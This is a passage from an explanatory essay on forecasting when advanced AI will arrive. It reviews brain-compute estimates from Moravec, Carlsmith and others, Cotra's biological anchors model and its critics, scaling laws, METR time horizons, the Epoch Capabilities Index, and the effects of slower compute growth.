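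If the estimates still disagree, the forecast should use a range of rates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress without more computing power. To set the model's rate, the paper combines four estimates, equivalent to 3.2×, 2.7×, 2.5× and 1.1× a year, into a distribution with a central figure of 2.5× and a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. It then runs the model 200,000 times with rates drawn from that distribution.

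Sustained acceleration occurred in 49 percent of the runs. It occurred in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 percent for the other five inputs combined. A forecast that used only the central value of 2.5× would not have shown how much the outcome depends on this rate.

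Pooling the four estimates is open to question. The lowest, 1.1×, comes from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' study and counts only gains that don't depend on scale. Tadepalli assumes that computing stays fixed, so gains that appear only as training runs grow arguably should not count. That would favor the 1.1× estimate over the pooled one.

Better experiments could narrow the range, especially tests of old and new methods at much larger scales. A slowdown in training compute would also help, because efficiency gains would slow too if s is high but continue if s is low. Epoch AI sees an early hint of this in 2026, when models had kept improving for a year without much growth in training compute. Ho thinks the improvement probably came more from better data than from scale-dependent methods. But developers now disclose so little about their largest runs that the slowdown itself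 is uncertain.

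## Forecasting from an estimate of the computing required

A forecaster can turn growth in computing into a date by estimating how much computing human-level AI needs and finding the year when someone can afford it. If computing grows at rate g, then

waiting time = ln(computing required / computing available) / g

The largest known training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose human-level AI needs 10³⁰, which is 2,000 times as much:

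| Growth in training compute | What continues | Years to reach 10³⁰ FLOP | Extra years if it takes 10³¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | The recent trend | 5 | 1.4 |
| 2.5× a year | Growth in the speed of the leading AI machines | 8 | 2.5 |
| 1.49× a year | Chip price-performance, with a fixed budget | 19 | 5.8 |

The first row is optimistic, because training compute will probably fall behind its recent trend before 2030.

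A tenfold error in the estimated computing requirement moves the forecast date by one to six years, which most forecasters could accept, but published estimates differ by much more than a factor of ten.

### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec based his 1998 forecast on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that did a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

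100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS

Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. Supercomputers of the time could do a few million MIPS, but Moravec thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which the trend in MIPS per dollar put in the 2020s.

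Moravec used chess to check the estimate. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine each one. At chess, Deep Blue therefore did the work of an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Deep Blue and Kasparov were about equally good, so the estimate is consistent with this result if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which Moravec found plausible.

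This is a weak check because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. An efficiency of a third or a three-hundredth would have seemed about as plausible and implied a brain of 10 million or a billion MIPS. Better software can also reach Kasparov's level on a 1994 personal computer, so the computing needed to play at a given level depends heavily on the program.

Anders Sandberg, commenting on the paper, thought Moravec's estimate might be 10 to 100 times too low. He gave two arguments, but only the second supports this. The first was that the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by those ratios gives 1 million to 10 million MIPS, which is less than Moravec's estimate. In the second, Sandberg divided the cortex into about 10⁸ columns of neurons, each connected to 1 percent of the others, for a total of 10¹⁴ links. If each link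 carries 100 signals a second and each signal takes one instruction, the brain would need 10 billion MIPS, or 100 times Moravec's estimate.

Moravec replied that volume was a better guide than the number of neurons, since evolution could as easily use one large neuron as two small ones. He also objected to counting signals, because a structure can produce many signals for each useful result. He accepted that the retina might not be typical and that the error could be in either direction.

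### How the forecast turned out

To compare Moravec's figure with a modern chip, Grace (2015) used a formula that Sandberg and Bostrom had fitted to past computers:

millions of FLOP/s = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89

By this conversion, 100 million MIPS is 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5070, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in 2025 at $549. Its 6,144 cores can each do two operations per cycle at about 2.5 billion cycles a second, for a 32-bit peak of 3.1 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. The RTX 3080 had reached nearly the same speed in 2020 for $699. $1,000 in 1997 is worth about $2,000 today, enough to buy the card and a computer to put it in. So Moravec's forecast of computing speed came true on time, which is impressive for an extrapolation of more than 20 years.

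It would have failed at Sandberg's figure of 10¹⁰ MIPS. The same formula converts that figure to 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about 60 times the speed of the RTX 5070. If price-performance doubled every 1.7 to 2.5 years, a card at that price would reach that speed between 2035 and 2040.

Moravec's forecast of memory was much less accurate. He allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 million megabytes, and expected memory to keep pace with speed, at about one megabyte per MIPS. The RTX 5070 has 12 gigabytes, about 8,000 times too little, which limits the AI models it can run. Llama 3.1 405B does about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token, so writing 40 tokens a second takes 3.2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, almost exactly the speed of the card. But the model's parameters take up 405 gigabytes at 8 bits each, so they do not fit in the card's memory.

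The forecast of AI itself has not come true so far. By late 2026, AI systems could do a lot of professional work in software and mathematics, but the best ones ran in data centers, and no home computer could run a system with general human ability. The humanlike robots that Moravec expected in the 2020s did not exist either.

His prediction of the order in which machines would overtake people was more accurate. He pictured computers as a flood rising over a landscape, covering arithmetic first, then chess and theorem proving, and finally locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. Computers did become good at theorems before housework. They learned to converse earlier than he expected because they could learn from text, without a body.

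### Other estimates of the brain

In 2020, Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded research on AI risk, made a widely used estimate of the computing needed to match the brain's abilities. The estimate starts with the number of signals between neurons. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, cites Carlsmith's figures of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 2 signals a second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, this gives roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith also considered several other methods, and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software.

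These estimates, converted to H100s at 16-bit peak speed, cover a huge range:

| Source | FLOP/s | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10¹³ | 0.03 |
| Carlsmith | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor and futurist | 10¹⁶ | 10 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, network of spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10²⁰–10²¹ | 100,000–1 million |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail within neurons | 10²² | 10 million |
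| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemistry within neurons | 10²⁵ | 10 billion |

Much of the disagreement is about which aspect of the brain a computer should match. Sandberg and Bostrom asked how much computing it would take to copy a brain at a given level of detail, while Moravec and Carlsmith asked how much it would take to perform the same tasks as a brain. The second question is the relevant one for most AI forecasts because no AI developer is copying neurons.

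In 2015 Grace calculated the cost of the computing in several of these estimates. The amount Moravec thought would match a brain would have cost about $3 an hour, so if he was right and hardware was all that mattered, computers should already have been replacing people. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's three estimates, computing would become cheap enough to compete with a person paid $100 an hour at some time between 2027 and 2055. Grace also questioned the $1,000 threshold. A $1,000 computer that worked 40 hours a week for a few years would cost about 16 cents an hour, so developers should be willing to pay far more. Grace thought $1 million was a better threshold, which would make Moravec's date a bit over a decade earlier.

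All these figures are for running a mind, but developers also have to train it. Moravec expected factories to train robots' programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those inside the robots. If a robot's computer matched his estimate for the brain, the factory's computer would do about 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. Grok 4's training used 500 times as much computation.

### Cotra's estimate of training compute

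Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, built the most influential forecast of this kind by estimating when developers could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did if people ran many copies of it. In an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she called this date a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI, which might come about in some other way.

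For her main estimates, Cotra used the formula

training compute = F × H × D

F is the amount of computing the model does per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra set it at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain, because she assumed human designs would be somewhat less efficient than the brain. D is the number of training examples, which grows with the number of parameters. Based on a comparison with existing networks, she expected the model to have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

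H is the effective horizon length, or how much experience the model needs before the developer can tell whether a change improved it. H might be a second for predicting the next word and years for running a company. Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty and considered three ranges, with medians of 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and one year.

With an illustrative 10¹⁴ examples, the formula gives 10¹⁶ × 32 × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10³¹ FLOP for the short horizon and 3 × 10³⁷ for the long one, so horizon length alone changes the requirement by a factor of about a million. Both results are within about a factor of three of Cotra's medians.

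Cotra combined the three horizons with three other reference points, which she called biological anchors:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles a person growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
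| Long horizon | Weeks to decades | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats all animal evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by a billion seconds, or 32 years, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this figure a thousandfold, partly because AI systems need much more experience than people do. GPT-3, for instance, was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text.

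The evolution anchor covers the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons. Cotra assumed a population of 10²¹ creatures at any time, each with a nervous system about as fast as a nematode worm's, at 10⁴ FLOP/s, which gives a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, instead worked from the energy available to living things and got upper bounds of 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, which are close to Cotra's total on a scale that covers 13 powers of ten.

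Cotra then ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. She reasoned that companies could already afford such training runs and would have done them if they produced transformative AI. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability. The argument was reasonable in 2020, but it assumed that companies would have recognized the opportunity. The computing used to train Grok 4 later fell between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP.

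The weights are personal judgments. Cotra gave an 80 percent chance that the long-horizon amount of computing, or less, would be enough, but could see how someone might put the chance at one third.

### When the computing becomes affordable

All the anchors assume the algorithms of 2020, so the forecast needs a rate of algorithmic progress as well as prices and spending. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* and *Transformative AI and Compute* list Cotra's assumptions. The last column gives the recent rates from earlier sections.

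| Input | Cotra's assumption | Rate per year | Recent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of computing | Halves every 2.5 years, up to a millionfold | 1.32× | 1.49× |
| Spending on the largest run | Doubles every 2 years after 2025, up to 1 percent of GDP | 1.41× | 3.5× |
| Algorithms | Halve the compute needed every 2 to 3 years, up to 10-fold to 100,000-fold | 1.26–1.41× | about 3× |

Together, the assumptions imply that effective compute grows 2.3× to 2.6× a year after 2025, compared with about 15× at the recent rates. Part of the difference is because Cotra expected spending to rise quickly until 2025 and then slow down, which had not happened by late 2026.

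Cotra broke down a possible 144-fold improvement in the price of computing over about 20 years. More efficient transistors would contribute a factor of 3, chips designed for deep learning a factor of 6, and three kinds of savings in manufacturing and development a factor of 2 each. A 144-fold gain in 20 years is a doubling every 2.8 years, slightly slower than the rate she used.

The combined forecast gave an 8 percent chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100, with a median of 2052. Many people considered that early. In a comparison by Epoch AI, four other model-based forecasts put the chance by 2050 between 8 and 25 percent.

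Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her forecast earlier, to a 15 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She had lowered her threshold for what counts as transformative AI, had come to think short-horizon training more promising, and had seen AI progress faster than she expected.

Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, extended the model in 2023. In Cotra's version, algorithms and chips improve at rates the forecaster sets in advance. Davidson added a feedback loop in which AI takes over part of the research on algorithms and chips, so both improve faster as AI gets better. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

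### Which inputs were wrong

Astral Codex Ten reports a 2025 review by John Crox that checked both models against Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6× a year, but it grew 10.7×, a difference that compounds to more than 200-fold over five years. Their forecasts of spending and prices were close. Their main error was underestimating algorithmic progress, which they forecast at about 1.3× a year and the data put at 3.0×. On a logarithmic scale, this accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall.

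Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown's figure of 1.7× a year for image classifiers. She lowered it because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for transformative AI. That adjustment caused nearly a third of the error in her rate, and the rest came from relying on image classifiers, where algorithms improved slowly. She had warned readers that she had spent the least time on this input.

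With the corrected rates, Davidson's model gives 2030, though the algorithmic rate is still uncertain.

Grok 4 can serve as a new starting point for Cotra's anchors. If algorithms improved 3× a year between mid-2020 and mid-2025, its 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP were worth 1.2 × 10²⁹ at 2020 efficiency. That is above the lifetime anchor's median and about 80 times below the short-horizon one. Effective compute would reach the other medians in these years:

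| Anchor | Growing 2.5× a year | Growing 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 2030 | 2027 |
| Medium horizon | 2039 | 2030 |
| Long horizon | 2047 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2055 | 2037 |

At the faster rate, a millionfold change in the horizon length moves the date by only seven years. But the later dates in that column are unrealistic. Reaching the evolution anchor in 2037 would take a training run of about 10³³ FLOP, over 20,000 times what the $200 billion machine projected for 2030 could do in 90 days.

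The starting point is also uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency grew 2.1× a year, the lower of the two rates suggested earlier for large models, training Grok 4 would have taken only 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP at 2020 efficiency. At Epoch AI's best guess of 10× a year, it would have taken 5 × 10³¹ FLOP, already past the short-horizon median. Grok 4 did not transform the world, so if the 10× figure is right, the short-horizon anchor's median is probably too low.

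Readers might have noticed this sensitivity earlier if the model had treated the growth rates as uncertain. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objected that the model used single numbers for prices, algorithms and spending, so uncertainty about them did not widen the final distribution. The comment was right about this, but it also argued that price-performance would improve more slowly than Cotra assumed. So far it has improved faster, at least for AI chips weighted by spending.

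Current AI systems also provide evidence about the horizon length. Astral Codex Ten considers the shortest horizon ruled out, because AI can already do tasks that take people seconds and, in early 2026, was approaching tasks that take them a day. But Cotra's horizon describes the feedback a model gets during training, not the length of the tasks it can do afterward. Developers trained these systems largely to predict the next token, then on problems that give feedback within minutes or hours. The systems can now do hours of work, which suggests that skills learned over short horizons carry over to longer ones. This makes the short-horizon anchor more plausible than it was in 2020.

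Transformative AI, as Cotra defined it, had not arrived by late 2026, but she gave it less than a 10 percent chance of being affordable by then, so events have not strictly contradicted her forecast. However, its inputs were wrong by enough that its median of 2052 is no longer a reasonable estimate.

### Whether the brain constrains the date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that the computing used by brains or evolution does not limit when AI will arrive, because engineers will build it in a different way. In his view, how much computing AI needs depends on what engineers know, and a new method can change that amount unpredictably. He also argued that averaging several numbers does not help if none has a known connection to the answer.

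Yudkowsky also argued that Cotra's median was too late. He reasoned that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then. AI would therefore come sooner, either because deep learning worked faster than expected or because something replaced it.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the criticisms he had heard of the report but defended its use. His reply on Cold Takes, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, argues that the method could set limits on the date without identifying the year. If training on the scale of evolution would be enough, and computing will eventually become cheap enough to do it, AI should arrive by then at the latest. A deliberately cautious version of Cotra's model, in which computing prices halve every 3.5 years and fall at most 10,000-fold, still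 gave a 50 percent chance of AI by 2100.

The bound is a useful argument against someone who is sure that AI is centuries away, but it depends on better algorithms as well as cheaper chips. The *GATE* model caps world computing at 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, so a run of 10⁴¹ FLOP would take all the world's computers 500 years even at that cap. Only the largest algorithmic gain that Cotra allowed, 100,000-fold, would make the evolution anchor feasible. The method also gives little indication of how early AI could arrive, because another approach might need less computing than any of the anchors.

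Writers were still arguing about this in 2026. Astral Codex Ten concludes that Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates, but that the new paradigm he predicted had not appeared, since AI had improved mostly through more computing and steadily better algorithms. It adds that the oddest anchors do little harm, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out and using only the medium horizon gives nearly the same result.

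*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that an absurd input should make people doubt the process that produced it, even if the input cancels out. Its main example is the evolution anchor, which is mostly computing by nematodes that had nothing to do with how humans evolved. The essay also argues that a change of the kind Yudkowsky predicted did happen when developers found that models answer better if they reason for longer. GPT-5 used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, while each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before.

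The essay's second argument is stronger. Cotra's model measures AI by its training compute, so it leaves out ability gained by using more compute on each answer. One commenter on the essay objected that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, which limits how far it can replace larger training runs. That limit loosens as inference gets cheaper. Yudkowsky's criticism of the method has held up well, but it does not forecast a date. Cotra's model at least let later analysts find the faulty input and replace it.

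### A very low estimate for 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, whose price projection has been fairly accurate so far, used the brain comparison to argue for a much later date. They put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4 percent. Their definition requires AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than a person would cost, and that is already in use on a large scale. They multiplied ten probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

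| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
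| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The 16 percent comes mainly from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's figure. An H100 in constant use costs about $1.19 an hour before electricity. At Carlsmith's estimate, one chip is enough, so AI already meets the $25 test. At 10²⁰ FLOP/s, matching the brain takes 100,000 chips, which cost $119,000 an hour. The 100-fold hardware improvement that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow would reduce this to $1,190, still 48 times the $25 limit. They still gave the step a 16 percent chance because they thought AI might need 10,000 times more or less computing than the brain.

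Their estimate for the brain now looks like a poor guide to how much computing AI needs for desk work. Llama 3.1 405B writes competent text at about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, three million times less than 10²⁰. More capable models may use considerably more, but they would have to be extraordinarily inefficient to need 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

The computing estimate affects the result less than it seems to. Even if running AGI were free, the answer would rise only from 0.4 to 2.5 percent, because the other nine steps would remain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low number, but they defend the method by noting that each probability already assumes success in the earlier steps. Assuming earlier success is correct, but people find it hard to imagine each step under those conditions. For example, investors would have a very strong incentive to build chip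 factories in a world that already had cheap AGI and capable robots, so 46 percent may be too low for that step.

Events through late 2026 cannot refute a forecast for 2043, but progress since 2023 makes the first three steps look much more likely. Raising the probability of each to 90 percent and leaving the others unchanged gives an overall probability of 7.6 percent, 19 times the original estimate. The remaining doubt is about robots, factories, regulation and war, which an estimate of the brain's computing cannot resolve.

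## Forecasting from the measured performance of AI systems

Forecasters can measure how AI systems perform at different levels of compute and extrapolate, instead of guessing how much computing a brain needs. Their results depend on what they measure, because a model's error in predicting text follows compute much more closely than its performance on useful work does.

### Scaling laws

Hoffmann and co-authors (2022), at DeepMind, trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to their losses:

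loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text grows. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

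DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. For nearly the same compute, DeepMind could train a model a quarter of the size on almost five times as much text. The formula predicts these losses:

280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens: 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.99
70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

Hoffmann and co-authors then trained the smaller model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on most tests. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher.

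Each further improvement in loss takes far more compute than the last. Ten times as much compute removes about 30 percent of the loss above E, if the developer divides the extra compute well between parameters and text. Starting from Chinchilla's compute, a tenfold increase lowers the loss from 1.94 to 1.86, and a hundredfold increase lowers it to 1.81.

The formula's predictions far beyond the original data are also less certain than its fit suggests. In 2024, Epoch AI refitted the formula to data recovered from the original charts and got 1.82 instead of 1.69 for E, the loss that the formula approaches as scale increases. The two versions' predictions for Chinchilla itself differ by only about 2 percent. With 10,000 times Chinchilla's compute, however, the original version predicts a loss of 1.75, which is below the refitted version's minimum of 1.82.

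### From prediction error to test scores

A small drop in loss can cause a large jump in a test score. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time solves 12 percent of such problems. At 95 percent per step it solves 36 percent, and at 99 percent it solves 82 percent. Someone who looked only at final answers would see a sudden jump in ability, even if accuracy per step had improved smoothly.

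OpenAI showed in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that developers can predict some of a model's performance in advance. It forecast GPT-4's final loss accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and its success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth. The small models all used the same methods as GPT-4, an advantage that outside forecasters lack.

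In 2024, David Owen of Epoch AI ran a broader test on models from many developers, using weaker models to predict the scores of models trained with ten times as much compute. Predictions of the average score on a collection of hard tasks were off by 6 percentage points on average, and predictions for individual tasks were off by 18. At 5× growth a year, compute grows tenfold in only about 1.4 years, so a forecast of a single ability several years ahead should have a very wide range.

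Tests also become less useful for measuring progress as scores approach the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that MMLU scores rose from 43.9 percent for GPT-3 to 86.4 percent for GPT-4 and 90.2 percent for GPT-4.1. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93 percent. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 was under 4 points, which reflects the test's ceiling more than any slowdown in AI.

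### Kaplan's objection to perplexity

Some developers still prefer loss as a measure of progress because it stays useful for longer. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the company's figures back to GPT-3.5. They are in log-perplexity, another name for loss. A value of 0.91 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next token is e^−0.91, or about 40 percent.

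GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a collection of OpenAI's own code, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. So even someone who could forecast loss perfectly would not know which abilities to expect.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer answered with his own company's figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, accepts that loss predicts how strong a model will be after pretraining, the main phase in which it learns to predict text. But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a later phase that rewards the model for solving problems. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, using Anthropic's version of a capabilities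 index that combines many tests:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points but have almost the same loss. Anthropic's best models gained about 14 points a year until early 2026, and at that rate a 22-point gain would take more than a year and a half. Claude Sonnet also rose from 130 to 140 across three versions with hardly any change in loss. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss than o3 but is less capable, so a legal threshold based on loss would cover GPT-4.5 before o3.

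Better pretraining still helped. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points above GPT-4o, and a model with both improvements would presumably beat either.

Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the measure if regulators relied on it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to every word containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite, however capable it is otherwise.

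Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses. A forecaster who tracked only OpenAI's losses would therefore have missed most of its progress for nearly three years. A change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens could explain part of the similarity. If the new tokens were 10 percent longer, a loss of 0.91 per new token would be equivalent to 0.83 per old token. Since GPT-5.3, the losses have fallen quickly again.

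### METR's time horizon

The research organization METR measures ability in a more practical unit. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to each model's success rate:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, b describes how sharply success falls on longer tasks, and h is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon describes task difficulty in human time, and the model itself may finish in minutes.

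Suppose a model has a 50 percent horizon of ten hours and an 80 percent horizon of two hours. Then b is 0.86, and the model would complete about 23 percent of tasks that take a person 40 hours. An employer who needs reliable work should therefore look at the 80 percent horizon.

METR's first study, in 2025, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster since then. Understanding AI reports METR's figures as 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. That is 10.5 doublings in about 47 months, or one every 4.5 months.

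The latest horizons are very uncertain because METR has few tasks that take people more than a day. Its range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and moving this one estimate from the bottom of the range to the top shortens the doubling time from 5.1 to 3.6 months. For the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, METR could give only a lower bound. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that model's horizon as "at least" 16 hours, which is at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks.

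### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, using a method that exam boards use to compare students who took different papers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A computer finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, explains that a model doesn't need a score on every test. If one model has scores on tests A and B and another has scores on B and C, the two can be compared through their results on B. New tests can replace outdated ones without breaking the series.

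The scale has no natural zero, so scores can be compared by difference but not by percentage. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes GPT-5 20 points better, not 15 percent better. On an unscaled version, Epoch AI estimates progress at about 0.6 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. This is equivalent to about 13 points a year on the published scale.

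Growth in both measures sped up in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the best index score began rising 90 percent faster in April of that year, and METR's time horizons 40 percent faster in October. It links the change to reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. In April 2026, Epoch AI checked four measures of ability and found an acceleration in three.

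Fitting a single line through the whole record would therefore have produced too low a forecast. Training compute grew at about the same rate before and after the change, so a forecast based only on compute would also have missed it.

### What happens if compute growth slows

Growth in training compute will probably slow before 2030 as money and electricity run short. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill et al., 2025) estimates how this would affect METR's time-horizon trend. It assumes that a model's horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and that algorithms improve because developers spend more on compute, some of which they use for experiments. Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Under these assumptions, the growth rate of horizons must be proportional to that of compute.

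OpenAI projects that growth in its computing will slow. Under that projection, the model predicts that AI will reach an 80 percent time horizon of one month seven years later than the simple trend implies.

A simpler case shows why the delay is so long. A 50 percent horizon of 12 hours must double 3.8 times to reach a working month of 167 hours. If horizons double every seven months while compute grows 5× a year, a drop in compute growth to 2.5× a year lengthens the doubling time to 7 × ln 5 / ln 2.5, or 12.3 months. In the last column, algorithms are instead assumed to keep improving 3× a year whatever happens to compute.

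| Growth in training compute | Years to one month, algorithms depend on compute | Years to one month, algorithms independent |
|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2.5× a year | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| 1.49× a year | 8.9 | 4.0 |

If spending stopped growing and only chips improved, the delay would be 6.7 years under the first assumption and 1.8 under the second.

A one-time loss of compute does much less harm than slower growth in compute. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that each step in ability takes a multiple of the previous compute, so a developer that gives up a large share of its compute loses relatively little ground. If compute grows 5× a year, losing half of it sets a developer back by about five months.

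Whitfill and co-authors deliberately leave out of their model the possibility that AI could do so much of the research that software progress becomes self-reinforcing without more compute. This simplification was reasonable for 2019 to 2025 but is much harder to defend for 2026.

### How current models use compute

The compute used in a single training run has become a poor guide to how good a model is. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. These include models that advanced the frontier. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. A forecaster who ranked models by training compute would have put Anthropic's near the bottom of the leading group.

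This is partly because developers now use compute in other ways. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at each problem, and the developer's program rewards the ones that succeed. Finished models also use much more compute per answer. For example, a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a 500-token reply, which an H100 running at peak speed can do in a tenth of a second. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs about 100 times as much compute, none of which counts as training compute.

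Developers also use their models as research assistants, so chips that once sat idle until people designed an experiment can now help design it. Hardware still contributes to progress through all these uses, so data on total computing capacity will reflect its contribution better than data on the largest training run.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

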